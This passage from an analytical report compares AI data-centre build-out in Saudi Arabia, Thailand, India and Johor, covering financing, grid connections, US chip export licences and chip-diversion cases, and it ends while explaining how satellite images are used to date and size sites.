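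Amin put the average cost of a data centre at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which implies $21 billion to $23 billion for 1.9 GW. Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi technology company, is building 250 MW for Humain at a similar price. Its contract is worth $2.34 billion, according to Fortune (2026), or about $9.4 million per megawatt. These prices exclude chips. Epoch AI estimated $38 million per megawatt for Stargate UAE, including chips. At that price, 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion, although Humain expects some hyperscalers to buy their own chips.

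The outside money reported so far would pay for less than a third of the buildings:

- Blackstone, the American investment firm that part-owns the data-centre company AirTrunk, agreed to an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).
- The state's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, offered up to $1.2 billion in a non-binding agreement, as TRENDS MENA reported. By November 2026 the two had signed deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).
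- Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion through a new fund. In September the fund's manager still needed the market regulator's approval, which Middle East AI News expected to take two to three months.

Together these come to $6.7 billion, which would pay for about 560 to 610 MW at Amin's prices, but much of it was not yet firm. Infra is also a state fund, so its loans do little to reduce Humain's dependence on the state.

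Alvarez & Marsal estimates that delivering about half of Saudi Arabia's announced capacity by 2030 would take up to $32 billion of debt. Saudi banks would probably not lend that much on their own, according to Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026).

Humain needs signed customers mainly to satisfy lenders. Amin told Martin that Humain could build faster but is matching construction to signed customers, because financiers first ask who will rent the space. He also said that all its capacity is sold before it is deployed. If so, the pace of building the next few halls depends on how quickly Humain can turn customer contracts into loans, rather than on demand. One American customer has reserved 50 MW of the 84 MW Nvidia expansion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Finding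 tenants for gigawatts will be harder, particularly after Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Humain also needs American licences for the chips.

### Contracts and grid connections

Even a fully funded project spends months in procurement. Humain used early contractor involvement for the infrastructure at Al-Saad. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) explains that competing firms submit designs and construction methods, and the client then chooses one team to do the work. This can prevent expensive redesigns, but it puts design work before the main contract. Ten months passed between the announcement of the campus and the tender for its first building. AirTrunk's project moved at a similar speed, with contractors still preparing bids six months after the partnership's launch, according to MEED's *Firms prepare bids for 250MW Airtrunk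 data centre* (2026).

The MIS contract has been quicker. Humain awarded it in December 2025, and MIS agreed to design and build the first 50 MW in 12 months, according to Zawya. In August 2026 Humain expanded the contract to 250 MW. MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS Deal* reported that work on the extra 200 MW had yet to start. Humain may have expanded the existing contract to avoid a new round of bidding.

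Amin says he is not worried about land or grid capacity. The ministry's August brochure lists 12.8 GW available across the grid, which supports him on the total amount of power. At a PUE of 1.4, Humain's 1.9 GW would need at most 2.7 GW of that, and 6 GW would need 8.4 GW.

The brochure promises land in under two months, a building permit in two months and temporary power for construction within six, but a full grid connection can take as long as 27 to 30 months. TNB's target in Malaysia is 12 months. A Saudi project that needs a new full-scale connection by the end of 2030 would have to apply by about the middle of 2028. As in Johor, the wait for a connection could determine when large sites open.

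The equipment in the Al-Saad tender suggests that Humain is preparing to power only part of the campus. The bulk supply point, where the campus would take electricity from the national grid, is rated at 2,000 megavolt-amperes. It can deliver at most about 2,000 MW, enough for 1.4 to 1.7 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4 to 1.2, which is less than the 2 GW planned for the first two plots alone. The tender's two substations total only 700 megavolt-amperes. It is sensible for Humain not to buy equipment for 6 GW before it has tenants, but it will need further grid works to fill even the first phase.

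### Can Humain still meet its targets?

Humain told Bloomberg in early September 2026 that its timeline remained on track despite the war, Hancock reports. It was referring to its goals for 2030 and 2034, and a company can miss several earlier dates without giving up such goals. But each delay raises the pace required to meet them. The table assumes that each target falls at the end of its year and that Humain will have about 50 MW running at the end of 2026. The 50 MW figure is a guess based mostly on the AMD chips.

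| Target or forecast | Period | MW a year needed |
|---|---|---|
| Humain, 1.9 GW by 2030 | 2027 to 2030 | About 460 |
| Humain, from 1.9 GW to 6 GW by 2034 | 2031 to 2034 | About 1,025 |
| Ministry's ambition, 3 GW of AI data centres by 2030 | From the first quarter of 2026 | At least 530 |
| Forecast reported by Semafor, 1 GW nationally by 2030 | From the first quarter of 2026 | About 110 |
| Actual national growth since 2021 | To the first quarter of 2026 | 94 |

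If Humain already has 200 MW running, it must add 425 MW a year to reach its first target, which is still faster than Johor has grown with many developers building at once. Growth after 2030 would have to be about 11 times Saudi Arabia's pace so far.

Outside forecasts are much lower. The 1 GW forecast implies that the country's capacity will grow only slightly faster than it has since 2021. S&P Global expects the market's IT load to grow 29% a year from 2024 to 2030. At that rate, the 290.5 MW of 2024 would reach about 1.3 GW. Even if every megawatt added after early 2026 belonged to Humain, it would have roughly 530 to 870 MW in 2030 under these forecasts, less than half its target.

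Smaller projects may supply much of the growth in the meantime. Zawya reported that MIS has a separate 36-month agreement to add 112 MW to existing data centres for an investment fund, starting with 72 MW. That averages 37 MW a year, about two-fifths of the country's pace since 2021. The state data authority's Hexagon site in Riyadh could eventually reach 480 MW, but MEED Projects' *SDAIA* lists December 2029 as the completion date for its first phase.

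Humain's own projects with a named builder, a tender or work under way come to about 700 MW: 250 MW with MIS, 250 MW with AirTrunk, 100 MW at NEOM and 100 MW at Al-Saad. The first sites in Riyadh and Dammam could add as much as 200 MW, or less if MIS is already building part of them. Even if all 700 MW opened by the end of 2028, Humain would need another 1.2 GW in the following two years to meet its 2030 target. It can do that only if it finances and orders several more buildings by 2028, so its 2027 contracts will be a better guide to its 2030 capacity than its current targets.

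## Have other new hosts grown as fast?

Neither Thailand nor India's new coastal sites have kept up with Johor. Thailand had 216 MW of data-centre capacity operating in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 46 MW in early 2022. It added about 40 MW a year, a tenth of Johor's pace since the end of 2023 and less than the UAE or Saudi Arabia added. In India, Google broke ground near the east-coast city of Visakhapatnam only in April 2026. The conglomerate Reliance Industries promised to open its first 120 MW at Jamnagar, on the west coast, by the end of 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have announced that the site was running.

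### Thailand's operating capacity

Knight Frank's *Bangkok Data Centre Market Overview* (2022), produced with DC Byte, has the earliest usable count. It lists 46 MW of live capacity in Bangkok in the first quarter of 2022, meaning space that was fully fitted and either sold or ready to lease. Bangkok then had nearly all of the country's capacity, since Knight Frank put Thailand at 0.7 MW per million residents, or about 49 MW for some 70 million people.

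The latest count comes from the research firm BMI, which found 145.8 MW in Bangkok and 70 MW in Chonburi, an industrial province to the south-east, according to TechNode Global. Knight Frank's "Bangkok" seems to have included part of Chonburi, because it lists the operator Supernap. Aurora Energy Research's *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026) places Supernap's site in the Eastern Economic Corridor, the coastal industrial zone around Chonburi. Knight Frank's 46 MW is therefore best compared with BMI's national total.

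Other figures for Thailand in 2026 range from 50 MW to 3,400 MW:

| Date | MW | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3,400 | IT power of 42 data centres, probably including unbuilt ones | The Straits Times |
| April 2026 | 50 | Four main operating sites in the Eastern Economic Corridor | Aurora |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 216 | Live capacity, whole country | BMI |
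| June 2026 | About 1,000 | Data-centre demand "today", whole country | Aurora |
| Mid-2026 | 859 | Capacity under construction | Cushman & Wakefield |

The 3,400 MW for Thailand in The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026) can't all be running, because officials counted only 35 operating data centres in September. Aurora's 1,000 MW is also much too high for operating sites, since BMI's 216 MW would draw about 300 MW at most at a PUE of 1.4. Aurora puts demand in Peninsular Malaysia at about 900 MW, which would make Thailand the larger market, although Johor alone had 1,110 MW in operation. The 1,000 MW is probably a starting value for Aurora's model of the power system, not a measurement.

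Thailand has grown mostly through small sites. The 35 data centres average about 6 MW each, based on BMI's total, and the three Amazon sites on Aurora's list have 10 MW each. A typical Johor campus is many times larger.

Johor's capacity has grown faster than Thailand's, rising twelvefold in two and a half years while Thailand's rose less than fivefold in just over four. Thailand's capacity has nonetheless risen about 44% a year since early 2022, and the research firm Arizton considers the country the fastest-growing market in Southeast Asia, according to Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*.

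### Approvals worth billions of baht

Much of the excitement about Thailand comes from investment approvals. *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Board of Investment (BOI), which grants tax breaks and other privileges, approved 88 AI and data-centre projects worth 886 billion baht (about $27 billion) in the first half of 2026. *Thailand approves $29bn data centre investment wave* (Peck) reports that one board meeting approved six projects worth 958 billion baht. TikTok's Thai company accounts for 842 billion baht of that.

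These sums are a poor guide to capacity. EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026) describes two smaller approved projects, Skyline's with 200 MW of planned IT power for 46 billion baht and Bridge Data Centres' with 134 MW for 24.6 billion. TikTok's money would pay for about 3.7 GW at Skyline's cost per megawatt, but only about 650 MW at the $38 million per megawatt, including chips, that Epoch AI estimated for Stargate UAE.

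The approvals that list megawatts are large compared with the capacity already running. In January 2026 the BOI approved seven projects, and the six that belong to True Internet Data Center, GSA and Stellar total 368 MW, according to W.Media's *Thailand approves 7 new data centers valued at US$ 3.1 billion* (2026). That is 1.7 times Thailand's live capacity a few months later.

Some approved projects have stalled. VietnamPlus' *Thailand approves 3.1 billion USD in data centre investments* reports that the BOI had to issue new licences to revive six of them, worth $9.2 billion, after problems with power, industrial land, visas and work permits. BOI approvals also don't cover most operating data centres. According to The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026), only 11 of the 35 had BOI promotion, and the other 24 had obtained permission through other channels.

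TikTok's project is the largest by value, but a smaller one is a better test of speed because it has a published size and planned opening date. In June 2025 The Portugal News (2025) reported plans for a 100 MW data centre about 100 km from Bangkok, due to begin commercial operations in the fourth quarter of 2026. If it opens by the end of 2026, it will have taken about 18 months from announcement and will add capacity equal to nearly half of BMI's national total.

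### The pause of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, a new national board in Thailand called for a pause on 49 data-centre projects under construction and 117 awaiting approval while officials wrote common standards. The Nation describes this as an order, but Danucha Pichayanan, who heads the state planning agency, told AFP that the government had no power to order a halt and had asked developers to cooperate. His account is probably more accurate, and it leaves unclear how many developers stopped.

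After a complaint about a data centre being built next to a Bangkok hospital, the city's governor said the case had exposed a gap in the rules, because developers could apply for permits as if they were building warehouses. Developers also dealt separately with electricity utilities, water authorities and local building regulators, so no single body saw a project's full demands. Officials had to gather information from 16 agencies to establish how many data centres were running.

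Thailand's cabinet approved a framework on 10 November that divides data centres into seven tiers by power demand and requires sites above 20 MW to be in industrial zones, according to the news site ThaiPublica (2026). The finance minister said some applicants had reserved electricity or obtained building permits to sell them on. Officials will re-check 57 projects and remove those whose backers do not intend to build. Malaysia's task force against "phantom demand" has a similar purpose.

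Projects still waiting for permits must meet the new standards before operating, but a single office will review each project as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026). The business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported on the day of the cabinet meeting that the draft policy would let projects that applied before 11 August go ahead. New applications may reopen in early 2027.

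The pause came after mid-2026, so it can't explain Thailand's slow growth up to then. It lasted about two months before the cabinet acted, so it need not delay a half-built site by much more than that. Developers without permits could lose more time, particularly if they chose land outside industrial zones.

### Thailand's grid

Thailand has plenty of power stations but not enough lines and substations where developers want to build. Reccessary's *Thailand’s data center boom hits grid ‘megawatt gap’ despite ample power supply* quotes an engineer at Black & Veatch who considers delivering power to crowded clusters the main difficulty. Johor has the same problem but had opened several hundred megawatts of capacity before it became serious.

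Thailand's state utility, EGAT, is spending about 31 billion baht to add 1.15 GW of transmission capacity in the Eastern Economic Corridor by the end of 2027. EGAT (2026) announced in February that the project was ready to deliver part of the power. At a PUE of 1.4, the full upgrade could supply about 820 MW of IT power, close to the 859 MW that Cushman & Wakefield found under construction nationwide. The upgrade would not be enough for the roughly 4 GW of data centres that Aurora projects for the corridor.

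The government is trying to spread the demand out. Data centres outside the corridor can be exempt from corporate income tax for up to eight years, compared with five inside it. Aurora knew of few projects that had taken up the offer. A separate pilot lets large data centres buy up to 2 GW of renewable power directly from generators, but no deals had been announced by June 2026.

If builders finish the 859 MW in two years, Thailand will add about 430 MW a year, more than ten times its average so far and slightly more than Johor adds now. To reach the 3 GW that BCG's *AI Infrastructure* proposes for 2030, Thailand would have to add about 620 MW a year from mid-2026. None of the hosts covered so far outside the United States has sustained that rate.

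### Visakhapatnam

India had about 1.5 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025, according to NiftyTrader's *Google Breaks Ground on $15bn Vizag AI Hub, Its Largest Outside US*, so the country as a whole is not a new market. Mumbai leads, and Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* describes Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar only as new areas attracting investors' interest.

In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, in the state of Andhra Pradesh (Google's *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*). The plan is for 1 GW across three campuses, with 5 GW as a long-term goal. Google's subsidiary Raiden Infotech asked the state for 480 acres and proposed to finish the first phase about two and a half years after approval, according to Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1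 GW Data-Centre Cluster*.

Preparations for Google's data-centre hub in Andhra Pradesh went quickly. *Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh* reports that the state handed over the land and that the ground-breaking was set for 28 April 2026, six months after the two sides signed their agreement. The first phase is due in July 2028, about 27 months after ground-breaking.

Whether 27 months is fast depends on the size of the first phase, which is unclear from the published accounts. If the first phase is the full 1 GW, Google will match the two American campuses that took 25 and 29 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. If it is a single building, 27 months is slow, because those campuses had their first buildings running after 16 months.

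State support is probably the main reason the project started so soon. Andhra Pradesh offers subsidised land and electricity and wants 6 GW of data centres by 2029, according to Construction Digital's *Google’s Mega AI Hub Build Propelling India’s Tech Growth*. That target looks unrealistic. Even with a deadline at the end of 2029, the state would have to add about 1.6 GW a year from the ground-breaking, four times Johor's pace. Google's first phase is not due until mid-2028.

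Hindustan Times' *India* (2026) reported in August that residents of Visakhapatnam and of Thane, near Mumbai, had held some of India's first organised protests against large data centres, over land, electricity and water. It did not report that the protests had stopped work on the data centres.

### Jamnagar

Reliance's project has a much earlier deadline. In February 2026 the company announced a plan to invest about $110 billion in data centres and AI over seven years. Its first site, at Jamnagar in Gujarat, was already under development, with more than 120 MW due by the end of the year, according to Built In's *Reliance Industries to Invest $110B in Data Centers Across India* (2026). The company repeated the 120 MW target at its annual meeting in June (Yadav, *Reliance AGM 2026*, 2026).

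That month Reliance also signed Meta as a tenant, agreeing to build it a 168 MW data centre within two years, with an option to expand, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). Reliance will handle the design, construction, renewable power and network connections, according to Reliance Industries' announcement, *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). The buildings will use desalinated seawater for cooling, so they should compete less with households for fresh water.

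Having one company provide nearly everything should cut the time spent coordinating suppliers, and Meta's lease should make the project easier to finance, but the project has not yet added any confirmed capacity. If the 168 MW opens on schedule in June 2028, the project will have added an average of 84 MW a year since the agreement, about twice Thailand's average.

### Many tenants or one anchor?

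Thailand has grown in roughly the same way as Johor, with many operators building data centres and leasing space to customers. TikTok's project could make one company far larger than the rest. Most Thai data centres are near Bangkok, which was already a small hub. BMI attributes part of the demand to spillover from Singapore, but Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 14 milliseconds, far longer than from Johor.

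Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar look more like the Gulf, where one powerful developer plans a giant campus. Their developers, Google and Reliance, are private companies, but Google depends on a state government for cheap land and power, much as G42 and Humain depend on their governments for capital.

| Project | Pattern | MW in first phase | Months to first power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton Digital Group, Johor | Many operators | 52 | About 12 from construction start |
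| Stargate UAE | One anchor | 200 | Almost 18 from land clearing, with no confirmed power |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | One anchor | Unclear | 27 from ground-breaking, if on time |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | One anchor | 168 | 24 from agreement, if on time |

So far, the Johor pattern has brought capacity online sooner, probably in part because developers there could start small. A substation with 70 MW to spare can supply a 52 MW phase but not a 200 MW one. A delay at one company's site also doesn't hold up its neighbours.

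Quick access to power seems to matter more than the number of developers. TNB could connect some sites in Johor within a year, while Thailand was still upgrading the grid in its main growth area in 2026. Thailand had many operators but added only 40 MW a year, and DayOne's first site in Batam took 34 months. Hubs that rely on one anchor can also grow quickly. New Carlisle, built for Amazon alone, opened with 398 MW after 16 months. Even Johor depends heavily on one campus, DayOne's Nusajaya, which had between a fifth and just over two-fifths of the state's operational capacity in mid-2026.

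Thailand fairly clearly added capacity more slowly than the UAE, even though its two capacity figures come from different firms. To match the UAE's 62 MW a year, Thailand would have needed a total of about 310 MW in the second quarter of 2026, so BMI would have had to undercount by nearly 95 MW. Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar can't yet be ranked by capacity added, because neither project has a confirmed figure for operating capacity. Jamnagar could get one within weeks if Reliance meets its deadline, but Visakhapatnam probably won't before 2028.

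## How far do US chip export licences set the pace?

American export licences have probably not delayed the Gulf's big AI data centres, because approvals arrived before the buildings were ready. They could matter more from 2027, in Saudi Arabia and especially in Johor. For three years, buyers in the Gulf needed a licence for advanced chips, while most buyers in Malaysia did not. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences in Malaysia too, except for American companies.

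### A powered hall still needs chips

An operational hall needs advanced chips to train or run large AI models, and American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of them. US export law also covers later sales between foreign countries and transfers within a country, so it can limit who uses a chip long after the original sale.

When the US refuses a licence, a country's operational megawatts don't change at first, but the load stays low because the tenant has no chips to install. Construction slows later, because tenants who can't get chips won't sign leases and banks are reluctant to finance halls without tenants.

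### The rules for the Gulf

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries, one of which included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. Officials were to presume approval for the Gulf, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Gulf buyers still had to apply and wait for a decision, and the presumption of approval set no deadline for one.

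In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to the whole world and capped the computing power that most countries could import. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration never enforced the caps. It withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance period ended, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

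The Gulf agreements followed within days. Press reports in May 2025 described a draft deal under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them and American companies would get the rest.

G42 waited another six months for a published approval, which was much smaller. On 19 November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet security and reporting conditions.

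The UAE gained much easier access to advanced chips on 10 July 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies (including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) can receive them there without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives as one reason the country's support for American military operations against Iran, in the war that damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE.

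### How many megawatts a licence can fill

A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kW at full load, or 1.9 kW per chip, including the rack's processors and switches. Network and storage equipment elsewhere in the hall raises this to roughly 2 kW of IT power per chip. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene give a similar figure. If each chip there is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the campus has around 400,000 chips on 824 MW, or about 2.1 kW per chip.

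**IT power in MW = number of chips × kW per chip ÷ 1,000**

Humain's own plans imply closer to 3 kW per chip, perhaps because they include spare power or assume newer chips. The table shows both values.

| Allowance | Chips | MW filled at 2 kW | MW filled at 3 kW | Years to fill 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, reported draft deal | 500,000 a year | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.7 to 1 |
| G42's share of that deal | 100,000 a year | 200 | 300 | 3.3 to 5 |
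| G42, approved November 2025 | 35,000 | 70 | 105 | 10 to 14, if repeated yearly |
| Humain, approved November 2025 | 35,000 | 70 | 105 | 10 to 14, if repeated yearly |

At 2 kW per chip, G42's reported yearly share of chips would fill the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. The chips it was approved to receive would fill between a third and a half of that capacity. But G42 didn't need to supply every chip itself, because OpenAI and Oracle could apply for their own licences and no longer need them in the UAE.

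The diffusion rule would have been far tighter. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives its standard allocation as 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country in total for 2025 to 2027. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the allocation comes to about 50,000 H100s. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, that much computing would fill only about 40 MW over three years, while Johor alone opened about 500 MW in 2025. Companies with special authorisation would have had separate allocations, so American hyperscalers could still have grown, but smaller operators would soon have run out.

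### Licences or builders?

G42 (2025) welcomed the November 2025 approval as a transition "from planning to deployment", which gives some support to the view that licences set the pace in the Gulf. The timing of Khazna's delay at Ajman might also fit, since the company had postponed that site by April 2025, when the diffusion rule was still due to take effect in May. But the building's new cooling system is at least as likely to explain the delay.

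The dates at Stargate UAE point much more clearly to construction. Satellite images taken three days before the approval show its first two buildings still going up. More than a year later, nobody had announced that either had power. If a lack of chips had been the main problem, the buildings would have been finished and waiting for them. Since July 2026 the project's main American partners have needed no licence, yet nothing opened there in the third quarter.

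Earlier growth in the UAE also fits poorly with the idea that licences were the main limit. The country's capacity grew fastest between late 2023 and the end of 2024, mostly after the licence requirement took effect. Some of the new halls were for ordinary cloud services, and builders had started many of them before the rule. But vacancy fell sharply over the two years to October 2025. This shows that the wait for chips did not put tenants off, though some may have leased halls and left them empty while they waited.

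Licences probably had more influence on what developers were willing to start. A private developer without state backing like G42's would have found it much harder to begin Stargate UAE before any chip approval had been published. Work on the eight further buildings needed for 1 GW might also have begun sooner if the supply of chips had been certain in 2025.

Saudi Arabia could be the first to reach the limit of its US chip licences. Humain's initial 50 MW site and its 84 MW expansion need about 45,000 Nvidia chips, and Humain also expected to deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026. Together these exceed the 35,000 chips in its published approval. Humain may have received further licences without announcing them, and its American customer for 50 MW of the expansion might obtain its own. But Saudi Arabia has no general exemption like the UAE's. Humain builds to match signed customers, so a slow licence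 could delay the start of construction.

The UAE's exemption also has limits. G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must become American or apply again, according to the Federal Register. The exemption also applies only if every end user is on the approved list, so G42 could fill a data hall with chips for OpenAI without a licence but would need one to do the same for, say, an Emirati bank. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Department has 30 days to decide each request.

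### Why Johor could buy freely

Malaysia was not in any of the three groups of countries covered by the 2023 rule. The diffusion rule would have changed that, but the US government did not enforce it. A Malaysian or Singaporean operator could therefore fill a hall in Johor with Nvidia chips without a licence, while G42 was waiting for US permission.

Chinese companies were the exception. They needed a licence to obtain the chips anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters on 31 May. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this applied even to Chinese-owned recipients in Malaysia, Singapore or the UAE. But Chinese companies could rent computing from an operator that owned the chips. Under the May guidance, bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop existing use.

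American officials had considered closing this route much earlier. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted limits on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia responded on 14 July by requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The permit could help stop smuggling, but it did not prevent customers in China from using chips that stayed in Johor.

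Looser export rules alone can't explain Johor's growth. Thailand and Batam had the same access to chips over the same three years but grew far more slowly. Johor also had spare electricity, quick grid connections and large industrial plots. It could use these advantages for AI without a US chip export licence, which the Gulf states needed.

### How much of the growth was Chinese?

No public survey appears to break down Johor's capacity by tenant nationality. DayOne's Nusajaya campus offers a rough guide, because DayOne's former parent, GDS, planned its expansion around Chinese customers. The campus had between a fifth and just over two-fifths of Johor's operational capacity in mid-2026. DayOne probably has non-Chinese tenants there too, since it leases buildings to Oracle in Batam, but Chinese companies also use other operators' halls. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix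 ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

An industry source in Shanghai told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that South-East Asian operators may have reserved half of the power in their future supply deals for Chinese clients. The source is anonymous and his estimate covers the whole region, so it is weak evidence for Johor. Together with DayOne's share, it suggests that Chinese tenants account for somewhere between a quarter and half of Johor's growth.

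The chip rules explain only part of that demand. GDS had announced its Johor site by November 2021, eleven months before the first restrictions on China. Some Chinese tenants run social media or online shops, which need data centres near their users regardless of the rules. But the restrictions gave AI developers a strong reason to rent abroad, and most of Johor's capacity opened after they took effect.

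Chinese developers may have had slightly less reason to rent chips in Johor from January 2026, when American officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences to export certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review instead. Developers who wanted chips outside that policy still had a reason to rent them in Johor.

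### The rule of November 2026

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia or Brazil. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement. The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies.

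The threshold is only 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about 760 H100s. At Abilene's ratio, these would use around 0.6 MW, compared with the 473 MW at Nusajaya. Networked sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several of them. It also needs a licence to switch chips bought for a permitted customer to a Chinese one.

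Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so some Chinese online shops and social media companies can carry on. Officials will consider other applications case by case. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) identifies Chinese companies that train AI models in Malaysia and Thailand as the ones the rule will hurt.

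Three days before the government released the text of the rule, banking executives reported that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Only a month earlier, banks had doubled DayOne's financing in Johor. Some of the pauses may end now that lenders can read the rule, but projects that depend on Chinese tenants will find it harder to borrow. Samuel Tan, who runs a Johor property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital had become more selective but had not fled.

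If Chinese tenants account for a quarter to a half of the roughly 400 MW that Johor adds each year, its yearly additions could fall by 100 to 200 MW, but only if officials refused nearly every licence and no one else took the space. American companies could take some of it, because they can still bring chips in without a licence. The Nation Thailand expects this exemption to give American cloud companies a similar advantage in Thailand (*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026).

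The Shanghai source thought that up to half of South-East Asia's signed future capacity might never be built, but developers would have dropped many of those projects anyway. Malaysia's trade minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at 23,500 MW, more than the peak demand of the whole peninsula, so he must have been counting unbuilt projects. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects.

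The halls already under construction will probably keep Johor's operational capacity rising through 2027 whatever happens. New construction starts in the first half of 2027 will be an earlier sign than operational capacity of how much Johor depended on Chinese demand.

### What the diversion cases have shown

Diversion means sending chips on to a user or country that the licence rules forbid. The largest known case in the region concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. On 24 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Three of the six are listed in Malaysia, including Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia then told data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven.

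The allegations are unproven, and they involve two different practices. If a company smuggles chips from Johor to China, Malaysia loses the computing power and its import records overstate how many chips it has. If the chips stay in a YTL hall and Alibaba uses them from abroad, they add to Johor's capacity and draw power from the grid. Before November 2026, it was unclear when renting chips this way broke American rules. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's new statements about earlier arrangements contestable.

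The cases also showed how little Malaysia's government knew about who was buying the chips. In mid-November it was considering a law that would let it monitor how data centres use high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). By 1 December it had asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The trade minister admitted that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). If the host government can't tell who has the chips, outside researchers have little chance of counting them from trade records alone.

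## What can satellite images show of these sites?

Satellite images show fairly reliably when builders cleared a site and roofed its buildings, and the cooling equipment outside allows a rough estimate of the site's power. They don't show the chips inside or, in most cases, whether anyone is using them. Some figures for the new hubs are forecasts, though they look like observations. Nearly half of the 473 MW listed for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in October 2026 is based on how its buildings looked six months earlier. The latest detailed image used in the forecast for Stargate UAE was more than a year old by December.

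### How Epoch AI gets from an image to megawatts

To find a site, Epoch AI usually starts with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, which may name only a town or county. Analysts then search satellite images of the area for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land there and recognised the type of building Amazon had used in Indiana. Local permits often give the exact address.

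The analysts then date each stage of construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less also show the fans on each cooling unit. The date a building starts operating is the hardest to establish, because a finished hall can look much the same with or without power.

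Some indirect signs help. Satellites record different colours a moment apart, so a spinning fan can leave coloured fringes in an image. Steam from cooling towers and cars parked at the entrances also suggest that a building is in use. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site records, includes several cases where such signs were important:

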